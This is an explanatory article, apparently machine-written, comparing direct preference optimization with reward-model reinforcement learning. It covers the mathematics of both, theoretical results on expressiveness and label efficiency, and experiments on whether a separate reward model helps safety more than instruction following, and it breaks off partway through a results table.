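# Direct preference training or a separate reward model: which suits safety and values, and which suits general instruction following?

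## How do the two ways of training on preferences work?

Developers first train a large language model to continue passages from the internet. The model can then write fluently, but it will not reliably answer a question, follow an instruction or turn down a dangerous request. Preference training is one of the steps that turn this model into an assistant. People, or AI systems standing in for them, compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training shifts the model towards the kind of response they chose. Developers do this in two ways. In reward-model training, they first train a separate model to predict the results of these comparisons, which gives them a score for any response, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring responses. In direct training, they adjust the language model on the comparisons themselves, without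 a separate reward model. The best-known direct method is direct preference optimization (DPO).

A common view is that direct training is enough to make a model generally helpful, but that safety, cultural sensitivity and hard trade-offs between values call for a separate reward model. Versions of this view appear in guides for practitioners. Metavert's *RLHF vs DPO* recommends reward-model training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for safety-critical applications, and rates the two methods equal for dialogue and instruction following. Its main reason is that a developer with explicit scorers can rate helpfulness and harmlessness separately and then set the balance between them. Mercor's *DPO vs. RLHF*, published by a company that sells preference data, also recommends RLHF for safety work. Neither guide reports an experiment that isolates this advantage.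 Microsoft (2026), by contrast, lists reducing harmful output among the best uses of direct preference optimization (DPO).

If the common view is right, a small team that trains directly on preferences because it is cheaper may release a model that is pleasant to talk to but unsafe. If that view is wrong, the same team could spend months building reinforcement learning infrastructure without making its model any safer.

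### Demonstrations, then comparisons

Both approaches normally start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The standard account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Researchers had already used human comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari players, and later to train models that summarise text. Ouyang and colleagues applied the idea to a wide range of instructions. For SFT, about 40 contractors wrote example responses to some 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.

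Imitation requires someone to write each good answer. Judging answers is easier, so the contractors next ranked four to nine model responses to each of about 33,000 further prompts. A ranking of four responses contains six preference pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The labels were noisy, with two contractors agreeing on the better response about 73% of the time. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, the contractors prioritized helpfulness in the training labels, and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. The best-known early success of reward-model training was therefore not aimed at safety above all.

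### From comparisons to a score

A preference pair records only which response won. To turn many such records into scores, most methods rely on a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends on the difference between the two scores:

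P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic (or sigmoid) function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 0, the model predicts that people will prefer A with probability σ(2), or 0.88. If they score 102 and 100, the prediction is the same. Adding a constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change the predictions, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

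A reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number where it used to predict the next word. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

With scores of 2 and 0, the loss is 0.13 if the label agrees with the scores and 2.13 if it contradicts them, so training is driven mostly by pairs that the model ranks wrongly. In cross-validation by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of other labellers 70% of the time. That is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with one another.

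### Optimising against the score

The language model in training is called the policy, written π, because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule for choosing actions; here an action is a response y to a prompt. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model. A second copy, frozen, serves as the reference model, π_ref. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average value of

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

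over responses that the policy itself produces. The prompt is fixed throughout, so the notation leaves it out. The first term is the reward model's score. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another; the coefficient β sets its strength. Without the penalty the policy would drift towards strange responses on which the reward model has no experience and its scores mean little, or would collapse onto one high-scoring answer.

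Ordinary gradient descent cannot optimise this objective, because generating text involves picking discrete words. Ouyang and colleagues instead used proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a further network, the value model or critic, estimates what score to expect. PPO makes the response more probable if it scores above the estimate and less probable if it scores below. PPO also clips each update, so once the probability of a response has moved by more than a set fraction since the policy produced it, moving it further in that direction brings no gain. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the critic. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes it, the policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each response's score with the others in its group.

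Both algorithms train the policy on its own current output (on-policy data), and the prompts don't need human labels. Ouyang and colleagues ran PPO on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The method became famous because labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### How DPO removes the separate reward model

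Few groups outside the large companies could reproduce this pipeline. In *Lecture 6* of his post-training course, Lambert recalls that in May 2023 many groups were struggling to build open versions of it, and most supposedly aligned open models had only been through SFT. That month, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford published an alternative. Their paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), showed that the objective above has an exact solution in theory, and that developers can use it to fit the policy directly to the preference pairs. The argument takes four steps.

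The first step finds the best possible policy for a given reward. It is the reference model, reweighted:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the objective by β and flipping its sign turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β))). Dividing the denominator by Z makes it a probability distribution and shifts the average only by a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. The rest is the KL divergence between the policy and that distribution, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so that distribution is the optimum.

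On its own the formula is of little use, since Z is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. The second step turns the formula around and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π_opt(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The last term is still impossible to compute, but it depends only on the prompt and is the same for every response. The third step puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. The two copies of β log Z cancel:

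P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π_opt(A) / π_ref(A)) − β log(π_opt(B) / π_ref(B)))

Everything on the right is now a probability that a language model assigns to a piece of text, and a computer can read those off directly. In the fourth step the policy in training takes the place of the unknown optimal one, and training maximises the probability of the recorded choices:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)))

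The DPO loss is the earlier reward-model loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward, and they subtitled their paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". DPO therefore does fit a reward model, which is the policy itself measured against the reference. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the implicit reward is higher for the rejected response. When the team removed that weighting, the model could degenerate.

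Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with a reward of 2 and B with a reward of 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one half, and β is 1. The optimal policy multiplies A's share by e², about 7.4, and leaves B's unchanged, so after normalization A has a probability of 0.88. We can recover the gap in reward from these probabilities. The log-ratio for A is log(0.88/0.5), or 0.57, and for B it is log(0.12/0.5), or −1.43, a difference of 2. Each log-ratio is lower than the original reward by β log Z, which here is 1.43, so adding that term back gives 2 and 0 again.

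| Reference probability of A | β | Optimal probability of A | Implicit reward of A | Implicit reward of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.57 | −1.43 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.34 | −1.66 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.45 | 1.51 | −0.49 | 2 |

Halving β weakens the penalty for departing from the reference model, so the optimal policy picks A 98% of the time on the same preferences. In the first row, the policy's 0.88 equals the Bradley–Terry preference probability only because β = 1 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability. The third row starts from a reference model that rarely writes A. The optimal policy there still produces the worse response more than half the time, although its implicit reward ranks the pair correctly and by the right margin. A model can therefore learn a preference perfectly by DPO's measure and still often produce the worse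 response. Exact reinforcement learning with the same penalty would have the same problem, because it would arrive at the same policy.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, the substitution loses no generality, because for every reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model, some policy has an implicit reward that expresses the same preferences. The equivalence may not hold with limited data and imperfect training. Their own experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4, used as the judge, rated DPO's output above a human-written summary 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. For dialogue, they trained on a dataset that Anthropic had collected for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but GPT-4 rated the responses only for helpfulness, so the paper that introduced direct training did not measure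 its effect on safety.

### Variants, and what "single-stage" leaves out

Many variants of DPO soon followed. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, sort them by the assumptions each one changes, and four of them recur in later experiments. Identity preference optimization (IPO) aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected log-ratios, which curbs DPO's tendency to widen the gap without limit when the labels are unanimous. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token (a token is a word or a piece of one), which weakens the incentive to write long responses. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single responses marked good or bad, so it needs no pairs. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a preference term to the SFT loss.

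Only ORPO is fully single-stage. DPO combines reward modeling and reinforcement learning into one stage but still follows SFT, although writers often call it single-stage, including Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford. When the Stanford team had no SFT model for the dialogue data, they made one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. OpenAI's customer guide also recommends SFT on preferred responses before DPO. Comparisons of "one-stage" and "two-stage" training therefore usually involve two and three stages once SFT is counted.

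### Memory and engineering work

PPO needs up to four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. Metavert counts all four, while Mercor leaves out the critic and counts three. GRPO needs three, DPO two, and SimPO and ORPO one. Because the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its log-probabilities once, store them and unload the model. According to Lambert, this cuts DPO's peak memory by about half.

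The number of models is only a rough guide to how much memory training needs, because the models differ in size and training updates only some of them. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters, but Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion and started the critic from it, so two of the four models were small. The DeepSeek report says the critic is typically as large as the policy. A critic that size takes up more than a quarter of the memory, because it is one of only two models that training updates, and an updated model needs several times the memory of a frozen one. Metavert's estimate that GRPO halves the memory requirement is therefore plausible.

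For many teams the larger burden is engineering. In PPO the policy must generate text throughout training, which is slow, and the results are sensitive to settings that take experience to choose. Rafailov and colleagues tested a publicly available PPO model trained on the Anthropic dialogue data and could find no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat the untuned base model. DPO generates nothing during training, and its core takes four lines of code in Lambert's lecture. Both methods need the same kind of preference pairs, and both use little compute compared with the model's original training. Mercor cites OpenAI's figure that all of InstructGPT's fine-tuning took under 2% of GPT-3's pretraining compute.

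### Three differences that comparisons run together

An experiment that compares DPO with PPO usually changes three things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of using a separate reward model.

The first difference is that a developer can test a separate reward model on its own, correct it and reuse it before any policy depends on it. With DPO, according to *Natural Language Processing* (2026), nobody can audit the reward signal independently of the policy. A developer can still compute the implicit reward of any response, but can change it only by changing the language model. The second difference is that PPO learns from what the policy writes during training, while plain DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs written earlier by the SFT model or, quite often, by an unrelated model. The third is the optimiser, the rule that turns feedback into updates. In PPO the KL penalty applies to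 every fresh response, while in DPO the reference model enters only through the loss on the recorded pairs, which Raheja and Pochhi argue leaves DPO more prone to overfitting.

Developers can separate these ingredients, and several common methods do.

| Method | Separate reward model? | Fresh responses from the model? | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO or GRPO with a reward model | Yes | Yes, continuously | Reinforcement learning |
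| DPO on a fixed dataset | No | No | DPO loss |
| Iterative DPO, labelled by people | No | Yes, each round | DPO loss |
| Iterative DPO, labelled by a reward model | Yes | Yes, each round | DPO loss |
| Best-of-N sampling | Yes | Yes, for every query | None |

Iterative DPO repeats DPO in rounds on new responses from the current model. Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model to pick one of N responses from the SFT model, without training a policy. Rafailov and colleagues included it because it separates the quality of the reward model from the difficulty of running PPO. They had no working PPO model for dialogue, so they used the best of 128 responses as a rough substitute, and DPO did about as well as this substitute.

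Their summarisation test, by contrast, compared the first two rows of the table, and PPO also had extra unlabelled prompts. DPO still won, even when both models moved from Reddit posts to news articles they had not trained on. On those articles, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference ones 36% of the time, against 26% for PPO's. DPO's stale data and lack of a reward model can't easily explain its win. If PPO came out ahead on some measure of safety, however, the cause could be its reward model, its fresher data or its extra prompts, and only a comparison between rows that differ in a single column could show which.

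## Can a separate reward model learn things that direct training cannot?

If separate reward models do better on safety and values, one possible reason is that they are more expressive, meaning that they can represent preferences that a directly trained policy can't. Expressiveness refers to the set of functions that an architecture can compute as its weights vary. Whether a model learns the right function from a limited number of labels is a separate question, with a different answer in theory.

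Under ideal conditions, the two approaches do equally well. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) proves that both reach the optimal policy if the reward model can represent the true reward, the policy can represent the optimal policy, and preference data are unlimited. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with any amount of data, training through a reward model produces the same policy as direct training if the reward model and policy classes can express the same reward functions and optimisation is exact. The reward model also can't add information, because it learns from the same labels as DPO and its scores for new responses add no human judgements.

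### When one of the models is too weak

Shi and colleagues judge a policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty. Still assuming unlimited data, they then ask what happens when one of the model classes can't represent the truth.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the optimal policy? | Better approach |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Tie |
| Yes | No | Reward-model training, or a tie |
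| No | Yes | DPO, or a tie |
| No | No | Depends on the two classes |

When the reward model is expressive enough but the policy is not, reward-model training learns the true reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO looks for the policy whose implicit reward best fits the recorded comparisons, which can differ from the best available policy. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) use an example with three responses to show how badly DPO can do in this case.

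Responses A, B and C have true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has one adjustable weight, w, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^w, e^(−w) and 1, so it can raise A above C only by pushing B below C. If almost all the comparisons are between B and C, DPO makes w negative because people usually prefer B, and this lowers the probability of A, the best response. The proof holds for large values of β, and the table shows the same example for β = 1.

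| Training | Probability of A | Mean reward | Mean reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all pairs B and C | 0.09 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| DPO, almost all pairs A and B | 0.51 | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| DPO, almost all pairs A and C | 0.87 | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | 0.48 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| Reward model, then exact reinforcement learning | 0.66 | 2.42 | 2.15 |

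With the wrong mix of pairs, DPO leaves the model worse than it was before training, and more data of the same kind won't help. The result of reward-model training doesn't depend on the mix, as long as the data contain enough comparisons to recover all three scores. Gopalan and colleagues show that when a model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the truth, DPO converges to the closest reward that the policy can express, with closeness weighted toward the pairs that occur most often in the data.

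They also propose a fix, AuxDPO, that needs no separate reward model. It adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response to account for the part of the reward that the policy can't express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on general chat preferences and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The original model answered 25% correctly, the DPO model 27% and the AuxDPO model 39%. They did not compare AuxDPO with reward-model training, so we don't know how much of the theoretical gap it closes in practice.

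Fresh data may not help DPO when the policy can't represent the optimum. Shi and colleagues construct such a case, in which iterative DPO, which they call online DPO, does no better than ordinary DPO.

When only the reward model is too weak, DPO has the advantage because it fits the comparisons directly, while reinforcement learning optimizes a wrong score. This case is realistic, since developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues count DPO's win over PPO in the original DPO paper as an example because the reward model there was small and only briefly trained. When both models are too weak, the approaches tie if the two model classes can express the same rewards, and online DPO can then beat both. If the classes can't express the same rewards, either approach can win.

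Shi and colleagues tested these cases on GPT-2-large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters. They used prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and an existing harmlessness scorer as a stand-in for the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. Reward-model training beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, but lost when only the reward model was weak or when both were. Because all the scores measured harmlessness, this was also a small test of the common view, and neither method won in every case.

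### Why the policy has the harder job

Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to be too weak than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores only finished responses, but a policy generates one token at a time, and the value of each token depends on what is likely to follow it.

Suppose that a first word can lead to two endings, with rewards of 2 and 0, and that β is 1. If the reference model writes the good ending 10% of the time, the value of the first word is log(0.1·e² + 0.9·e⁰), or 0.49. If it writes the good ending half the time, the value is 1.43. The rewards are the same in both cases, but the policy has to learn a different number. In general, with s standing for the next token,

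value(token) = β log( average over s of e^(value(s)/β) )

where the average follows the reference model's probabilities. For the last token, the value is simply the reward. The policy therefore has to learn a mixture of the reward and the reference model's habits at every step, while the reward model only has to learn the reward. This may be why OpenAI could train InstructGPT's largest policy against a reward model about one thirtieth of its size.

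### Does a reward model need fewer labels?

A more complicated target should take more examples to learn. To prove this, Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which each response has two tokens. The first token has d features, only k of which affect its reward. Its value can still depend on all d features, because it includes what the reference model would write next. Error is the average squared mistake in the reward difference between two responses. With n labelled pairs, it is of order k log d / n for the reward model and d / n for DPO.

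In this example, 50 of 1,000 features matter, or 5%, which is within the 4.2% to 7.5% range that Shi and colleagues cite for a real reward model. The table omits constants, so only the relative sizes are meaningful.

| Labelled pairs | Reward model, ideal method | Reward model, practical method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.035 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00035 | 0.019 | 0.001 |

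With 10,000 labels, the ideal reward model has about a third of DPO's error. But the ideal method limits the model to 50 nonzero weights, which requires a search through subsets of the features that quickly becomes infeasible. For a computationally efficient method, the proven bound is the square root of the ideal one, which at 10,000 labels is worse than DPO's. The proof that no method can improve on d / n for DPO also requires on the order of d² labels, or about a million here. These figures are upper bounds, so a practical reward model may do much better than its column suggests, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will beat DPO. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, add that the result relies on nonstandard reward models and on an estimation method tailored to one particular true reward.

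The experiments are more favorable to reward models. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2-large on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, both as a reward model and with DPO, and compared how well the two judged responses. They did this once with labels for the "better" response and once with labels for the "safer" one. As the number of labels fell, the reward model judged better than the DPO model on both. Shi and colleagues report no larger lead on the "safer" labels, although one would be expected if safety especially needed a separate reward model.

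### New wordings and new subjects

A reward model also has to score responses unlike those in its training data. Razin and colleagues trained separate and implicit reward models from the same six language models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same data and loss. They then measured how often each reward model ranked new pairs of responses correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
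|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Differently worded mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The separate reward model did better on new wordings, while the implicit reward did better when trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues attribute the first result to how each model computes its score. A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. The implicit reward is a sum of log-probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probability of one phrase can lower the probability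 of another with the same meaning, because the two compete for the same place in the sentence.

Razin and colleagues found the most extreme case of this effect in a simpler experiment. They trained models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed, using four hand-written versions of each. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models were still right every time, while the implicit rewards were right about 2% of the time, far below chance.

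This could matter for safety, because a policy that has learned to avoid one wording of a dangerous answer may still give it in other words or another language. That is an inference, since Razin and colleagues used no safety data in these tests and measured how well the models ranked responses, not what the models wrote.

### Responses that nobody compared

DPO's loss depends only on the probabilities of responses in the dataset. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, show why this matters with an example of three responses. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and C a probability of 0. In the dataset's only comparison, A is preferred to B. If a and b are the policy's probabilities for A and B, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which is minimized when b = 0 and a > 0. A policy that gives A a probability of 10% and C a probability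 of 90% therefore minimizes the loss, even though C appears in no comparison. PPO can't arrive at this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for any policy that gives C a nonzero probability.

The example depends on the reference model giving C zero probability. A real language model gives every possible response at least a small probability, so PPO could favour C too if the reward model overrated it. The example also assumes that training reaches the exact minimum of the loss and may end at any of the many policies that share it. If each response had its own weight and training started from the reference model, C's probability would stay at zero. In a real model the responses share weights, so an update meant for A and B can also change C's probability.

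To see whether something similar happens in training, Xu and colleagues trained small neural networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the training data from 0.11 to 0.23. The separate reward model also overrated such responses, but PPO's KL penalty on newly generated responses kept their probabilities low. PPO's advantage therefore did not come from a better reward model. The team then compared the methods on real dialogue and code, and PPO performed better.

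Raheja and Pochhi's general principle is that, to be sure of reaching the optimal policy, DPO needs data that cover every response a policy might write, while PPO needs data that cover only the responses the best policy would write. Even full coverage isn't enough if the policy is too weak. The example from Gopalan and colleagues shows this, because its reference model covers all three responses with equal probability.

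### When judging is simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues offer an explanation for the success of reward models that holds even when both the reward model and the policy are expressive enough. Many problems, such as Sudoku, have solutions that are easier to check than to find, a difference known as the generation–verification gap. They suggest that human preferences are often similar, so that a rule for telling good summaries from bad ones is simpler than a policy that writes good summaries. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples, so a reward model can get close to the true rule quickly. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO has to search among all policies. This advantage depends on labels being limited, because DPO would catch up with unlimited data.

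They tested it by training Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. They used the DPO loss throughout to rule out differences between optimisers. One policy learned directly from human comparisons. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, and ran DPO on the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest. The second policy's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the lead stayed about the same with fewer human labels. A second pass of ordinary DPO did not close the gap.

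Two further experiments removed the difference in difficulty between writing and judging summaries. In one, the summaries were only two words long, which makes writing about as simple as judging, and the reward model's advantage shrank to about one point. In the other, the true reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written one. A judge would need the human summary of every post, and a policy with the same information could write it out. The reward model brought no improvement in this experiment. Both experiments still used fresh responses, so fresh responses alone can't explain the reward model's earlier lead. Swamy and colleagues also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

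Razin and colleagues dispute one version of this argument, which holds that the implicit reward is a poor judge because the policy must learn to write good responses before it can recognise them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but computer scientists believe that finding one is hard in general. The implicit reward recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the separate reward model, yet the same policy never produced a correct route. A policy can therefore learn to judge responses without learning to write them. This rules out the gap between judging and writing as the reason implicit rewards rank responses less accurately, but Razin and colleagues accept that the gap may still explain why DPO produces worse policies.

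### Is it simpler to judge safety and cultural sensitivity?

If Swamy and colleagues are right, a separate reward model should help with values when a good response is easier to recognise than to write. They tested this only on summaries, so extending the idea to safety or culture is an inference.

Safety probably includes both kinds of case. If someone asks outright for instructions to make a weapon, a good answer is a short refusal, which is easy both to recognise and to write. The theory therefore predicts little benefit from a reward model, as with two-word summaries. A worried parent's question about household poisons needs a reply that is useful in an emergency but leaves out details that would help a poisoner. Checking a reply for both qualities is probably easier than writing one that has them, so a reward model should help more. But some dangers are hard to recognise, and deciding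 whether a chemistry answer contains a workable synthesis may take as much expertise as writing it.

Cultural judgement may fit the theory less well. Whether advice about marriage or mourning is appropriate depends on the country, religion, generation and family, and a reward model would need to learn the norms for each combination. A policy that had learned the same norms could often write a suitable answer. This resembles the ROUGE-L experiment, in which judging required a separate fact for every post and the reward model brought no benefit. If the comparison holds, a separate reward model would help least in an area where people commonly expect it to matter most. However, people often notice that a remark is offensive without being able to suggest a graceful alternative, and in such cases judging is easier than writing. The theory also assumes a single true reward, which may not exist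 when people disagree.

Researchers could test this by training reward models of several sizes on safety labels and on cultural labels. If small reward models ranked responses about as well as large ones, as they did for summaries, judging them would probably be simple enough for a separate reward model to help.

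## On the same data, is the gap wider for safety than for instruction following?

If the common view is right, a model trained through a reward model should outperform a copy trained directly on the same preference pairs, and its lead should be wider on safety than on ordinary instructions. The two fullest tests date from 2024 and used models of the Llama 2 generation. Their headline results agree with this prediction, but in both tests the safety gap depends heavily on which pairs were used for training.

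### Five datasets and one outlier

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that PPO's average lead over DPO was 2.3 points out of 100 on safety and 0.1 on instruction following. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open assistant model that had been through SFT but no preference training, separately with DPO and PPO on each of five datasets. For PPO, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs and took the prompts from the same dataset, so neither method had extra labels or prompts. They then ran 11 benchmarks and grouped the scores into categories.

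| Preference data | DPO, safety | PPO, safety | PPO's lead on safety | PPO's lead on instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | 67.3 | 79.4 | +12.1 | −1.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 | −0.1 | +1.6 |
| Average of all five | 87.6 | 89.8 | +2.3 | +0.1 |
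| Average without Chatbot Arena | 92.7 | 92.5 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

PPO's whole safety lead comes from the data from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote on pairs of chatbot responses. On the other four datasets, DPO was ahead on safety by an average of 0.2 points, and PPO compared better with DPO on instruction following than on safety, although differences this small mean little. PPO's lead on the average of all categories was statistically significant, but a paired t-test on the five safety differences alone gives a p-value of about 0.4, so its safety lead could easily be due to chance.

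The near-tie on instruction following is an average of larger differences on individual benchmarks. PPO led by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares the model's responses with reference ones, and it also tended to do better on the older AlpacaEval 1. Since its average lead across the category was only 0.1 points, it must have trailed by about three points or more on IFEval, which checks explicit constraints such as a minimum word count.

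Before preference training, the Tülu model scored 91.8 on safety. Training on Chatbot Arena votes lowered that score by 24.5 points with DPO and 12.4 with PPO. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers who voted generally preferred more toxic responses. If so, PPO's lead doesn't show that a reward model learns people's safety preferences better, because a method that learned less from these votes would also score higher on safety. DPO also improved slightly more on instruction following, as we would expect if it had learned more from the votes.

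The training settings may explain part of this. Ivison and colleagues used a β of 0.01 and three passes over the data for DPO, but a β of 0.05 and one pass for PPO. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the SFT model. They chose these settings in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, where moving further did not harm safety. PPO's smaller loss in safety on Chatbot Arena may therefore come more from staying closer to the SFT model than from using a reward model. The smaller loss is still a practical advantage for a developer who has to use votes of unknown quality.

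Changing the dataset had a much larger effect than changing the algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 datasets, safety scores ranged from 58.1 on a 2024 collection of Chatbot Arena votes to 93.1 on HH-RLHF and Nectar. That 35-point range is about 15 times PPO's average lead. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found the choice of data critical for DPO, and a small curated mixture outperformed larger individual datasets on a range of benchmarks.

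### What the safety score measured

Ivison and colleagues' safety score combines two benchmarks. ToxiGen uses prompts designed to draw out hateful text about particular groups, and a classifier measures how many of the model's continuations are toxic. XSTest contains 200 unsafe requests and 250 harmless ones that resemble them, such as asking how to "kill" a computer process. The XSTest score falls when the model answers an unsafe request or refuses a harmless one.

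Neither benchmark tests cultural sensitivity, conflicts between values, or persistent attempts to trick the model. Outside Chatbot Arena, every model in the comparison scored between 91.8 and 93.4. That left little room for improvement, so a real advantage on harder safety problems might not have shown up.

Some of the reward models also ranked safety pairs poorly. Ivison and colleagues tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks a pair of responses correctly. The 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback scored 52.2% on safety pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. PPO against this reward model left the policy's safety score unchanged at 91.8. The UltraFeedback row is therefore weak evidence of what a reward model that ranked safety pairs accurately could do.

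A reward model of the same size, trained on a mixture of six datasets, scored 85.9% on the safety pairs, 34 points higher than the UltraFeedback reward model. Each reward model then chose the best of 16 responses from the SFT model. The XSTest score was 84.6 with the UltraFeedback reward model and 86.2 with the mixture model, compared with 85.3 for the SFT model without selection. This difference of less than two points between the reward models suggests that poor safety judgement was not the main limitation. However, selection can only choose among responses that the SFT model already writes, so full PPO training might have improved the score more.

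Ivison and colleagues also trained a newer model, Llama 3 8B, on UltraFeedback. PPO, using a reward model of the same size, scored 56.0 on instruction following, while DPO scored 50.4. On safety, PPO scored 91.4 and DPO 91.7, both slightly below the SFT model's 92.8. The reward model gave a clear gain on instruction following and none on safety, the reverse of what the common view predicts. This result comes from only one dataset and one model, but it fits Shi and colleagues' small GPT-2 experiments, in which the reward model's lead was no larger on safety labels.

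### A gap of 44 points

Xu and colleagues found a far larger difference. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset in which annotators marked each response as safe or unsafe and judged which response in a pair was more helpful and which was safer. Xu and colleagues combined these judgements into a single preference, choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They started from Llama 2 7B after SFT on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and example responses.

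The SFT model gave safe responses 41.6% of the time. DPO raised this to 55.4%, and PPO to 99.5%. Xu and colleagues then changed the DPO training step by step to find out why it did so badly. In the table, higher helpfulness scores are better, and a score of zero matches Beaver, a model released by the SafeRLHF team.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
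| DPO, starting from the Alpaca model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after further SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
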